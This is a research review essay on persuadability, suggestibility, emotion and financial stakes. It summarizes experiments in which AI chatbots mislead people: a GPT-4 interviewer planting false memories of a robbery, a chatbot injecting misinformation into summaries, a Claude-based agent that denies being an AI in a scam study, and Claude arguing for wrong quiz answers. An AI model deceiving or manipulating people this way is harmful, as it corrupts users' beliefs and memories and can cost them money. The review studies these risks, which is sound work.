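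A high persuadability score is a person's own report that conversations tend to change her mind. If researchers found that people with high scores change their views more after chatting with an AI, they would have shown only that people who call themselves easily persuaded are right, not why they are easily persuaded. Similarly, a doctor who asks patients whether they faint easily may predict quite well who will faint during a blood test without learning the cause.

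The prediction would still be useful, but it can't be taken for granted. Graham and Coppock found that people were poor at judging whether a single message had changed their opinion, and the persuadability subscale requires much the same judgment about a lifetime of conversations. People who never notice being influenced will honestly give themselves low scores, while those who like to think of themselves as open-minded may give themselves high ones.

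The other subscales can help avoid this circularity. For example, a statement about feeling cold when others shiver doesn't mention opinions. If people who agreed with it also moved further towards a chatbot's position, compared with similar people in a control chat, researchers would have learned something new about persuasion. If only the persuadability statements predicted movement, suggestibility would not have explained it. Researchers would also have to rule out a habit of agreeing with any statement, which can raise both a person's score on every subscale and her agreement with the chatbot. The later StP-II scale avoids some of the circularity by including habits such as thinking before acting.

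Stein and colleagues left questionnaires of this kind out of their meta-analysis because they found no published studies comparing them with the other tests. They mention unpublished research that found a moderate association between the MISS and direct suggestibility. Until researchers publish such comparisons, a link between questionnaire scores for "suggestibility" and persuasion may not involve either of the traits that the older tests measure.

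### Chatbots that plant false details

The text-only experiments most similar to Gudjonsson's test are those in which a chatbot questions people about something they have seen. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. One co-author, Elizabeth Loftus, has studied how questions distort witnesses' memories since the 1970s.

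After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group went straight to the memory test. A second answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online form, and a third answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. Five of the questions contained something false. For example, one asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

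The last group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, now several generations old. The chatbot asked the same questions but commented on every answer. When participants accepted that there was a car, it told them that they were right and that the camera had probably captured it. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match the records, but that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The chatbot combined leading questions with criticism, two pressures that Gudjonsson's scale applies separately.

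People took the memory test after another short break and again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five false details that they said they had seen.

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure means that the average participant accepted 1.82 of the 5 details, not that 36.4% of participants were misled. The scripted chatbot did not do significantly better than the form, so the chat window itself may add little, while the comments made a clearer difference.

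The false memories lasted, as Chan and colleagues emphasize, but people who had been asked no misleading questions also made more errors after a week. The GPT-4 chatbot's effect relative to that group therefore shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4.

If every participant questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot had had the same 36.4% chance of accepting each detail, luck alone would have given their totals a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.08. The actual figure was 1.24, so luck could account for about three quarters of the variance even if everyone were equally gullible. In the online-form group, the standard deviation expected from luck was 0.92 and the actual figure was 0.82. These calculations are rough because each group had only 50 people and there were only five details. Luck's share would also be somewhat smaller if some details were easier to accept than others. Still,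 the results give little reason to think that a distinct group of participants was especially easy for the chatbot to mislead.

The researchers examined 16 characteristics and found that three were associated with false memories. People had more false memories if they had used chatbots less, had more experience with AI in general, or were more interested in crime. Need for cognition, age, education and emotional arousal after the video had no detectable effect.

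The results for experience are odd, because people who know AI well have usually used chatbots too. When two characteristics overlap this much, a statistical model can give them opposite signs for reasons that have little to do with either. The participants also answered the questions about their experience and interests after the interview, so the interview might have affected their answers. And the analysis predicts how many false memories a person had, not how many the questioning caused.

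In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), the same group then tested a chatbot that misleads without playing a police officer. The 180 participants each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how they were then split into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further. One read an honest AI-written summary of the article, and another read a summary containing false points. The last two discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether a given point had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were false.

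People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous online summary, reports that they had 2.92 times as many false memories as people who had only read the article. In an example from the summary, the chatbot, discussing shop security, mentioned rumors that government grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance and then immediately asked how the reader would balance security and privacy, so a reader who started thinking about privacy had already left the rumor unchallenged.

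The misleading summary had a smaller effect than the chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih writes that the difference was too small to rule out chance. Conversation may well be more effective than plain text, but a chatbot can also repeat and elaborate a false point over several messages, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of conversation itself.

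*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* mentions that better-educated people formed slightly more false memories. This is weak evidence, given its source and because the robbery experiment showed no such effect. Neither experiment included a suggestibility test, so nobody knows whether the people who falsely remembered the car would have scored high on Gudjonsson's scale.

A plain text that contradicts a single detail can be enough to distort people's memory of what they saw. In Sim, Eiger and Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), people watched an animated car accident and read a ChatGPT summary of it a day or two later. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, the summary named either the correct road sign or the wrong one. Of those who read the correct version, 83.6% later identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the wrong one.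 This comparison doesn't include people who read no summary, so part of the gap may come from the correct version refreshing people's memories.

Telling readers that an AI had written the summary did not significantly protect them. 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the experiment, reports that familiarity with AI and trust in it also made no difference. That finding fits poorly with the robbery experiment and with *The Decision to Verify* (2026), in which people looked up facts with a chatbot. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted it more were right less often, and people who knew more about chatbots were right more often. Perhaps knowing about chatbots helps people who can check an answer but does little for people who must rely on memory.

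### Accepting a false detail and giving up a belief

Before the interview, participants in the robbery experiment had no opinion about the robbers' car, so they had no belief to give up. The chatbot mentioned the car in a question about something else and gave no reason to believe it existed.

Psychologists disagree about what happens in memory at that point. *Time in mind*, a review on time and memory, describes three accounts. The false detail may overwrite the original memory, it may exist alongside the original and come to mind more easily, or people may remember both and confuse their sources. None of these accounts involves weighing evidence. People also have little reason to suspect the detail afterwards, because it now seems to be their own recollection. Pataranutaporn told Flam in *AI doesn't just lie — it can make you believe it* that people don't usually question their own memory.

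Suggestibility tests differ from experiments in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories. In those experiments, participants first describe a theory they believe and explain why. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI condensed the description into one sentence, and the researchers measured how strongly participants believed it. The belief is therefore the participant's own, and she knows it is under discussion and can reply. Evidence also matters a great deal. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) recounts that such conversations stopped working when researchers had the AI persuade without counterevidence.

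The same person could easily resist a leading question but not a persuasive argument, or the reverse. A reader who enjoys finding flaws in arguments may be hard to persuade with a weak case for a conspiracy theory, but a leading question contains no argument for her to criticize. Someone who remembers the video very well would reject the suggestion about the car at once, but her memory would be of little help against a good argument about climate policy.

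## Whether emotional volatility makes people easier to move

When people say that emotional people are easy to sway, "emotional" can mean at least three things. Suppose three customers open the internet provider's chat to cancel their contracts. Omar has a volatile temperament; he has always lost his temper quickly and recovered just as quickly. Ines is usually calm, but she is in a passing state of emotional arousal because a neighbor has just shouted at her about a parking space. Tom is in lasting distress; he has slept badly for months because he is getting divorced and may lose his job.

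Evidence about one of them may not apply to the others. If anger makes people easier to persuade, Ines is vulnerable this evening, while Omar is vulnerable only when something has annoyed him. The finding may not apply to Tom, who may be too tired to get angry.

### Volatility and withdrawal

Researchers usually measure an emotional temperament as neuroticism, the tendency to have frequent and strong negative emotions. In 2007 the psychologists Colin DeYoung, Lena Quilty and Jordan Peterson published the Big Five Aspect Scales, a questionnaire that divides each of the five broad personality traits in two. It splits neuroticism into volatility, which covers irritability and quick changes of mood, and withdrawal, which covers worry, self-doubt and sadness. Someone who lies awake worrying about a purchase but never raises her voice scores high on withdrawal but not on volatility.

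People who score high on volatility tend to score high on withdrawal too, which can hide an effect of either. Suppose that, among equally withdrawn people, a message moves people 2 points further for each extra standard deviation (SD) of volatility, and that, among equally volatile people, it moves them 2 points less for each extra SD of withdrawal. An overall neuroticism score, which combines the two traits, would then be unrelated to persuasion. Measuring volatility alone would reveal only part of its effect. If the two traits correlate at 0.6, someone 1 SD above average in volatility is typically 0.6 SD above average in withdrawal, so the message would move that person only 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 points further than average.

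Very short personality tests cannot separate volatility from worry. The Ten-Item Personality Inventory has two items on neuroticism, and one of them, "anxious, easily upset", combines worry and volatility in a single rating. The experiment on climate and trade arguments found no effect of emotional stability, but its questionnaire was just as short, so the result is weak evidence about volatility.

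Volatility may also overlap with low agreeableness. In *A meta-analysis on individual differences in primary emotional systems*, proneness to anger correlated with agreeableness at −0.41. Researchers who compare only equally agreeable people may therefore remove some of the differences in volatility they want to study.

### Why emotion could work in either direction

Anxiety can distract readers from a text. In McGuire's model, this makes them harder to persuade because they take in less of the message. But they may also miss the flaws in a bad argument, which would make them easier to persuade.

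She may also want the feeling to stop. Agreeing with someone can bring approval, and buying the product can end an unpleasant conversation. But a frightened reader can get the same relief by deciding the message is nonsense. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) reviews research on health messages that use fear. According to one theory, people accept such a message if they believe they can cope with the danger, but become defensive and may even move away from the advice if the threat seems too great for them to cope with. For example, a letter about carbon monoxide from old boilers might work well if it offers a free inspection and badly if the only remedy is a boiler the reader can't afford.

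Research on mood has produced several competing theories. In one, people take a good mood as a sign that all is well and rely on shortcuts, but take a bad mood as a sign of trouble and check the argument. In another, happy people choose what to read so as to stay happy, while sad people are less choosy because almost anything might cheer them up. Wood concluded that the available results fitted both. One experiment found that anger made people process a message slightly less carefully, which does not easily fit any general rule about bad moods.

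Wood also reports a pattern that helps explain why studies of fear have conflicting results. More fear went with more persuasion when researchers measured how activated people felt, but it went with less persuasion or made little difference when they measured unpleasant tension. A questionnaire that asks only how upset someone is may therefore miss the activation that goes with persuasion.

### Waiting to meet a critic

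Janis also found in the 1950s that socially anxious people were somewhat easier to persuade. In *Social Anxiety, Opinion Structure, and Opinion Change*, Sears (1967) objected that such correlations could not show whether anxiety was the cause, and tried to create the anxiety experimentally.

Each participant, a Yale student, sat alone and read a description of another student. Some expected to discuss the American economy with a harsh critic at the end of the session, and others with someone equally well informed but tolerant. Another group read about the critic but expected no meeting. Everyone then received a handwritten essay, supposedly by the student described, that argued strongly against the participant's view of the economy. Sears had measured that view about three weeks earlier and now measured it again, on a scale with a range of 12 points.

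| What the student expected | Students | Average movement towards the essay |
|---|---|---|
| To meet the critic | 29 | 4.41 |
| To meet the tolerant partner | 19 | 2.74 |
| Not to meet the critic | 19 | 2.63 |

The threat of criticism added about 1.7 points. The students were probably not just trying to please the critic, because he would not see their final answers and they said on the same pages that they disliked him. It is less certain that anxiety caused the change, because Sears asked students what they thought of their partner, not how nervous they felt. A student who expects a cross-examination may also study the essay more carefully or borrow its arguments.

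When students knew the critic only on paper, he had no advantage over the tolerant partner. A text-only partner whom the reader will never meet may therefore be unable to create this kind of pressure, although a chatbot that criticizes a person's answers might create some.

Sears had also given the students a six-item questionnaire on lasting social anxiety, including stage fright and fear of criticism. Those who scored high were no easier to persuade, and if anything were persuaded slightly less. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, and Sears suggested that temperament might matter only at the extremes. Still, the temporary threat made a visible difference in the same experiment.

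### Excitement, frustration and misleading advertisements

Fraudsters often try to get people excited or upset before asking for money. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this works on 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40.

Participants played a rigged reaction game for money. To create excitement, the researchers had players lose a relatively large sum, such as $5, and then win money back bit by bit to applause. To create frustration, they let players win first and then lose gradually to booing. A calm version involved only small sums and no sounds. After each of eight rounds, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They rated from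 1 to 7 how much they believed a claim in it and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost were no concern.

Excitement raised people's intention to buy by 0.49 points and frustration raised it by 0.50, each with a margin of error of about 0.4. The effect did not differ significantly between the age groups. Neither emotion significantly changed how far people believed the advertisements, so arousal seems to have made them want the products more without making them more gullible. The effect was modest, about the same size as the drop in intention to buy that went with scoring 4 or 5 points (roughly one SD) higher on a vocabulary test.

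However, these figures come from only 139 of the 231 participants. Kircanski and colleagues included people in the excitement and frustration conditions only if the game had aroused them enough, and people in the calm condition only if it had not. The effect was weaker when they included everyone.

Selecting people this way partly undoes the random assignment, because it compares people who are easy to arouse with people who stayed calm. If excitable people are keener shoppers whatever their mood, they would report a stronger wish to buy even if arousal had no effect. The researchers found that the people they kept and the people they dropped did not differ in age, mental ability or attitude to financial risk, but they did not report a measure of emotional temperament. Volatility could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of temporary arousal.

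### Emotion and false headlines

*Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of 87 articles, reports that happy people tend to believe false stories and sad people to doubt them, that anger encourages mental shortcuts, and that anxiety makes people more willing to consider opposing views.

*Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports results that look simpler. The researchers asked 409 Americans how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, then had them judge 20 political headlines, half of them false. For nearly every emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, people who felt it more strongly found the false headlines more believable. The pattern was similar for "nervous" and "hostile". On a scale from 1 to 4, the predicted rating of a false headline was 1.50 for people with the lowest level of negative emotion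 and 2.45 for those with the highest. Belief in true headlines hardly varied with emotion.

That is a large difference, but careless answering could produce much of it. Most participants gave low ratings both to their emotions and to the false headlines, so someone who clicked at random would seem both more emotional and more gullible. Martel and colleagues reply that if inattention were to blame, people who felt more "interested", "alert" or "attentive" should also have been worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and they were not. But people often rate themselves near the middle on such words, and random clicking has little effect on an average already in the middle. This could also explain the result for true headlines, which averaged about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6 in the researchers' later experiments.

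Those four later experiments, with 3,884 participants in total, provide causal evidence about relying on emotion, though not about feeling emotional. Martel and colleagues told some participants to judge headlines by relying on emotion and others to rely on reason. In three of the experiments, a control group got neither instruction. On the scale from 1 to 6, false headlines averaged 2.32 with the emotion instruction, 2.23 with the reason instruction and 2.20 with neither. The emotion group's average was only 0.12 points above the control group's. The researchers describe this as a rise of about 10% because they measure from the bottom of the scale, which makes the two averages 1.32 and 1.20.

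Even this small effect was essentially absent in the fourth experiment, which used 1,175 people from a different online panel, perhaps because fewer of them followed the instruction. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. People can trust their gut while calm, so these experiments don't show what would happen to Ines after the argument about parking.

### Gloomy chatbots and charitable giving

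A chatbot can change a reader's mood while trying to persuade her. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 360 previous charity donors from the EU and the UK each chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The versions covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers told the pessimistic ones to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope.

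Afterwards each participant decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. The amounts raised did not differ significantly between the eight chatbots (p = 0.07; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time). Pessimistic chatbots did lower people's self-rated mood by 1.85 points on a nine-point scale and their self-rated sense of control by 1.17. The chatbot people were given accounted for about 18% of the variation in mood but only 4% of the variation in donations. Self-reported arousal did not differ significantly between chatbots, so the experiment tested the effect of low mood rather than excitement.

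Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more money than optimistic ones (p = 0.05). Genç and colleagues write that people gave "significantly more" to the pessimistic ones, which overstates a small, borderline effect. They suggest that sad people may have given money to feel better, but participants who felt better gave more, by about €0.52 for each point of mood. If better mood had caused the larger donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.96 less per person (1.85 points of mood × €0.52). Giving may instead have cheered people up, since they seem to have rated their feelings after deciding.

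A chatbot's character could still have a small effect. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between the optimistic and pessimistic chatbots would take about 390 people in each group, and the study had about 180. People also had trouble recognizing some of the characters. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbots raised more than a plain request would have. It also didn't report neuroticism, so it doesn't show whether volatile people responded differently.

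### Neuroticism and phishing

Phishing emails, which imitate a trustworthy sender to steal passwords or money, are a more practical test of temperament. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes one study in which neurotic people responded more often to emails promising a prize. In another, they were less trusting and saw more risk, which made them more likely to mistake harmless emails for phishing. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be right, since someone can find a prize hard to resist and still be suspicious of most other emails.

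*It’s the deceiver and the receiver* suggests that results conflict partly because many researchers test each person with a single phishing email. Persuasion studies that used a single message had the same weakness. One study that used 50 emails found only weak correlations between personality traits and susceptibility, from −0.11 to 0.18. But its participants knew the study was about phishing, and there were only 58 of them, so each correlation had a margin of error of about 0.26.

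Larger studies might find a link between neuroticism and falling for phishing, but it would probably be of little use for spotting victims. In *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, which covers 48 papers, Sommestad and Karlzén found that 21% of people fell for the emails on average. If neuroticism correlated at 0.10 with falling for a phishing email, the rate would be about 25% among people 1 SD above average in neuroticism and 17% among people 1 SD below. Researchers would need about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting this correlation. In *How the big five psychological factors affect phishing*, Gordon and Russ-Eft (2025) describe the role of the Big Five as unclear, and *The Role of Phishing Victims’ Neuroticism* is about why studies of that trait disagree.

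Research on related questions gives little sign of a strong effect either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs* found a correlation of 0.03 between neuroticism and belief in conspiracy theories in combined data from 11,456 people (margin of error −0.02 to 0.09). Even a correlation of 0.09 would account for less than 1% of the differences in belief. However, these data measure what people already believe, not how they respond to persuasion. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* links being defrauded among older adults to lower mental ability, conscientiousness and honesty-humility (a trait of sincerity and modesty), and its conclusions do not mention neuroticism.

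All these results concern neuroticism as a whole. They make it unlikely that neurotic people in general are much easier to deceive, but volatility and withdrawal could still have opposite effects.

### Months of stress

The evidence on lasting distress comes from people who have already lost money. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey for AARP, an American organization for older people, that screened more than 9,000 adults and questioned 3,280 in detail. The 1,085 who had lost money to a scam reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 among the others.

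Stress may well have made the victims easier to deceive, but the survey can't establish that. Losing money can lead to debt or family conflict, and people looking back on a bad year may remember more of what went wrong. Victims had also encountered 58% more fraud attempts. If everyone had the same small chance of falling for each attempt, the extra attempts alone would make victims about 58% more likely to lose money. So stressed people may encounter more scams, for example while looking for work or a loan, without being more easily persuaded by any one of them.

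### What arousal would mean for a volatile person

Passing arousal has the best evidence of the three, mainly from Sears's experiment and, less certainly, from the misleading advertisements. Lasting distress is associated with fraud, but there is no good evidence that one causes the other. The case for a volatile temperament is mostly indirect. Volatile people are aroused more often, so they should more often be easy to persuade.

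A rough calculation suggests that this would make little difference on average. Suppose volatile people are worked up 30% of the time when a persuasive message reaches them, and other people 15%. If arousal adds half a point to a seven-point rating, as in the advertisement experiment, volatile people would score only 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 points higher on average. A persuader who writes at random moments would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing Omar over Ines, but would gain the full half point by writing to Ines just after the argument about parking, even though she is normally the calmer of the two.

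## What changes when money or other real stakes are involved

In most persuasion experiments, people lose nothing by changing their minds, as when a student came to believe that Hindenburg was a great statesman. But Nora's decision about her internet contract affects what she pays every month, and someone who believes a fraudster may lose their savings. Stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses by being persuaded, might make everyone more careful. They might also change who is persuaded, in which case experiments with nothing at stake would be a poor guide to who needs protecting.

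### Three kinds of involvement

Psychologists first studied the related question of whether people are harder to persuade about things that matter to them, and got conflicting results. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined 38 studies and argued that researchers had used "involvement" to mean three different things.

The council letter that argues for turning a car park into a weekly market can involve readers in three ways. A shopkeeper whose customers park there may gain or lose income, so her involvement is outcome-relevant. A resident who sees parking for disabled drivers as a matter of justice has value-relevant involvement. Another resident, who has to discuss the plan at a public meeting tomorrow and wants to come across well, has impression-relevant involvement.

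The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more persuaded highly involved people were than less involved people. A negative number means involvement made people harder to persuade.

| Kind of involvement | Studies | Overall | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

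(Two studies varied two kinds of involvement, so the studies add up to 40.)

Personal consequences seem to make people more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones, and these effects cancel out in the overall figure for outcomes. In a typical experiment, Petty and Cacioppo told some students that their own university might introduce a compulsory final exam, and told others that a distant university might. Students who might have to sit the exam had a reason to read the arguments closely. Across studies, the average involved student was more persuaded by strong arguments than about 62% of uninvolved students, but more persuaded by weak arguments than only about 40%. The result for weak arguments is less certain, because the studies disagreed a good deal. Need for cognition is supposed to work in the same way, except that the motive to think comes from the person rather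 than the circumstances.

Values work differently. According to the theory behind those studies, people who care deeply about an issue find more positions unacceptable, so they are more likely to reject a message whatever its arguments. But in 10 of the 15 studies, researchers sorted people by their existing commitments instead of assigning involvement at random, so the committed people may also have known more or already disagreed more with the message. Excluding three studies with unusual results shrinks the average effect from −0.48 to −0.32.

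Stakes can change who is persuaded if they make people read more closely. Someone who usually trusts an official letterhead may notice that an argument is weak when her income depends on it. Someone who usually skims and remains unconvinced may now read closely enough to be persuaded by a strong argument.

However, the students' answers in these experiments had no consequences for them, even though the exam itself might have. All 38 studies measured persuasion with a questionnaire soon after the message, and students who came to favor the exam did not have to take it as a result. Johnson and Eagly also had readers rate how strong the arguments were, so a false argument that looks convincing counts as strong. Having a lot to lose might make a careful reader more likely to accept such an argument.

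### A questionnaire for scam victims

In fraud, people lose money because they were persuaded. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026).

In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) developed the StP-II scale mainly to measure what makes people go along with fraudulent offers. They began with nearly 140 statements from nine existing questionnaires on traits that earlier work had linked to fraud or persuasion. Using answers from 779 online workers, almost all born in India or the United States, they dropped statements that did not fit the rest. They then used factor analysis to sort the remaining 54 into ten subscales.

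To see whether the scale predicted anything, Modic and colleagues put it on the website BBC Future in 2014 and analyzed 6,609 responses. Respondents read descriptions of ten common scams, such as an email about a lottery win or an apartment at half the usual rent. They reported which ones they had received in the past three years, how believable these had seemed, and whether they had responded or lost anything. Forty-two percent had responded to at least one scam, and 22% had lost something.

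The last three columns show whether each subscale predicted these outcomes at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), with the other subscales held constant.

| Subscale | What it covers | Found a scam believable | Responded | Lost something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premeditation | Thinking about future consequences | No | No | No |
| Consistency | Wanting to act in line with earlier choices | Yes | Yes | No |
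| Sensation seeking | Wanting new and intense experiences | Yes | No | No |
| Self-control | Resisting impulses | Yes | No | No |
| Social influence | Being guided by other people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similarity | Wanting to be like others or to stand out | Yes | No | No |
| Risk preferences | Willingness to take financial and ethical risks | No | Yes | No |
| Attitudes towards advertising | Seeing advertising as good for the economy | Yes | No | No |
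| Need for cognition | Enjoying effortful thinking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uniqueness | Choosing unusual products | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Modic and colleagues count three subscales as predictors of loss, but two of them meet only a looser threshold of p < 0.1. Each extra point on the uniqueness subscale was associated with about 7% higher odds of losing something. Premeditation accounted for more of the variation in questionnaire answers than any other subscale, but it predicted none of the three outcomes.

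The paper also reports how well each set of predictors worked, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall rate and 1 means perfect prediction. The figures were 0.10 for finding a scam believable, 0.07 for responding and 0.31 for losing something. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because that analysis also used whether people had responded to a scam as a predictor. Responding multiplied the odds of a loss by about 12, which is unsurprising because most of these scams cannot cause a loss unless the person responds.

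The total score correlated at 0.25 with how believable people found the scams on average. Calculated from the published test statistics, its correlation was about 0.13 with responding and 0.09 with losing something. Correlations with yes-or-no outcomes tend to be lower, which explains part of the drop. At 0.09, about 26% of people who scored one standard deviation above average would have lost something, compared with 18% of those one standard deviation below, so a bank that warned only its high-scoring customers would miss many victims.

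Even this small difference may not come from the traits. Respondents described their experiences with scams before they filled in the scale, so remembering a loss could have changed how they described themselves. They had also chosen to take part, and three quarters had a university degree. They had not all faced the same scams, so a person could have avoided being scammed because she had never received a convincing one.

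### A week of texting with a false friend

An experiment can expose every participant to the same fraudster. In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported that a chatbot had done better than people in an experiment on the friendly stage of a romance-investment scam. In these scams, fraudsters befriend or court someone by text, often for weeks, and then steer them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describes the experiment.

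Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, texted two strangers on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day each. They thought the study was about how people form relationships online. One stranger was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic. The agent denied being an AI. Both strangers kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

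In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), participants trusted the AI more than humans, by 3.78 to 3.31 on a five-point scale, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and less certain for how reliable participants thought their partner was.

The AI also got about ten participants (46%) to agree to install its app, while the human partners got about four (18%). The probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large depends on how many people agreed to both requests. It is about 3% if all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, and about 18% if none of them did.

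The two requests also differed. Greenberg reports that the AI asked people to try an app it said it had programmed itself, while the human suggested a video game. Many people who don't want another game on their phone would still test a friend's work as a favor. The researchers explained that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. But they could have swapped the requests for half the participants, which would have separated the effect of the request from the effect of the partner.

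Installing an app is at least an action, but people risk far less by doing it than by making a bad investment. Gressel and colleagues therefore do not treat the 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money. Their interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations suggest that fraudsters prepare for the caution people may feel when their savings are involved. Victims first see small gains on the fake investment site and can often withdraw real money. By the time a large sum is at stake, even a careful person has what looks like strong evidence that the investment works.

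The interviews also reveal a problem with studying victims. Scammers look for people who have money and seem lonely, responsive and trusting, and they drop those who reply rarely or keep raising doubts. If victims turn out to be lonelier than other people, part of the reason may be that scammers chose to pursue lonely people.

The experiment was too small to show what kind of person gave in. With 22 participants, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a trait's correlation with trust or agreement only if it were about 0.57 or stronger. That is much stronger than almost any link found so far between personality and persuasion.

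### Paid to be right

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion when being misled could cost people money. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

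Paying quiz takers for correct answers makes their answers better evidence of what they believe. In an unpaid study, someone may agree with a persuader just to be polite, but a paid quiz taker would expect to lose money by giving an answer she thought was wrong.

| | Share of correct answers | Difference from taking the quiz alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
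| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |

People were still misled when money was at stake, and Claude misled them about twice as much as paid human persuaders did. We don't know whether the money made people more resistant, because the experiment had no unpaid group.

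Over the whole quiz, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterward (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

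The quiz is also rare evidence of how much people differ when being misled costs them money. If everyone had had the same 67.5% chance of following Claude on each question, luck alone would have given people's totals a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 20 points, so luck accounts for a little over half of the variance. In the experiment with false memories of a robbery, luck could account for about three quarters.

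Knowledge probably explains little of the remaining spread. Someone who knows all the answers follows Claude only when it is right, which is about 50% of the time, so someone who follows it 90% of the time must also be following it when it is wrong. Some people therefore seem to have followed Claude much more readily than others. But this need not be a lasting trait, since a person who happened to catch Claude in an obvious error on the second question may have distrusted it for the rest of the quiz.

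### Giving away a bonus

In the quiz, people wanted the right answer, and the persuader could help or hinder them. A fundraiser asks people to knowingly give up money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,888 people each had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to a professional canvasser, and a control group to an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

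People who talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than the control group, with a margin of error of about 5p. The canvassers raised donations by 7p, though their true effect could be anywhere from about 2p to 12p. The AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' range is so wide.

Much of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. It persuaded only about 6 more people in every 100 to give, but its donors gave 13p more on average than the canvassers' donors. A study that only counted donors would miss the effect on someone who would have given 40p anyway but was persuaded to give 60p.

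These donations were real, unlike the virtual €10 in the earlier experiment with gloomy and cheerful chatbots. But £1 is a small amount to lose, particularly for people who have just received it. Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision low-stakes and say the results might differ for large or recurring donations.

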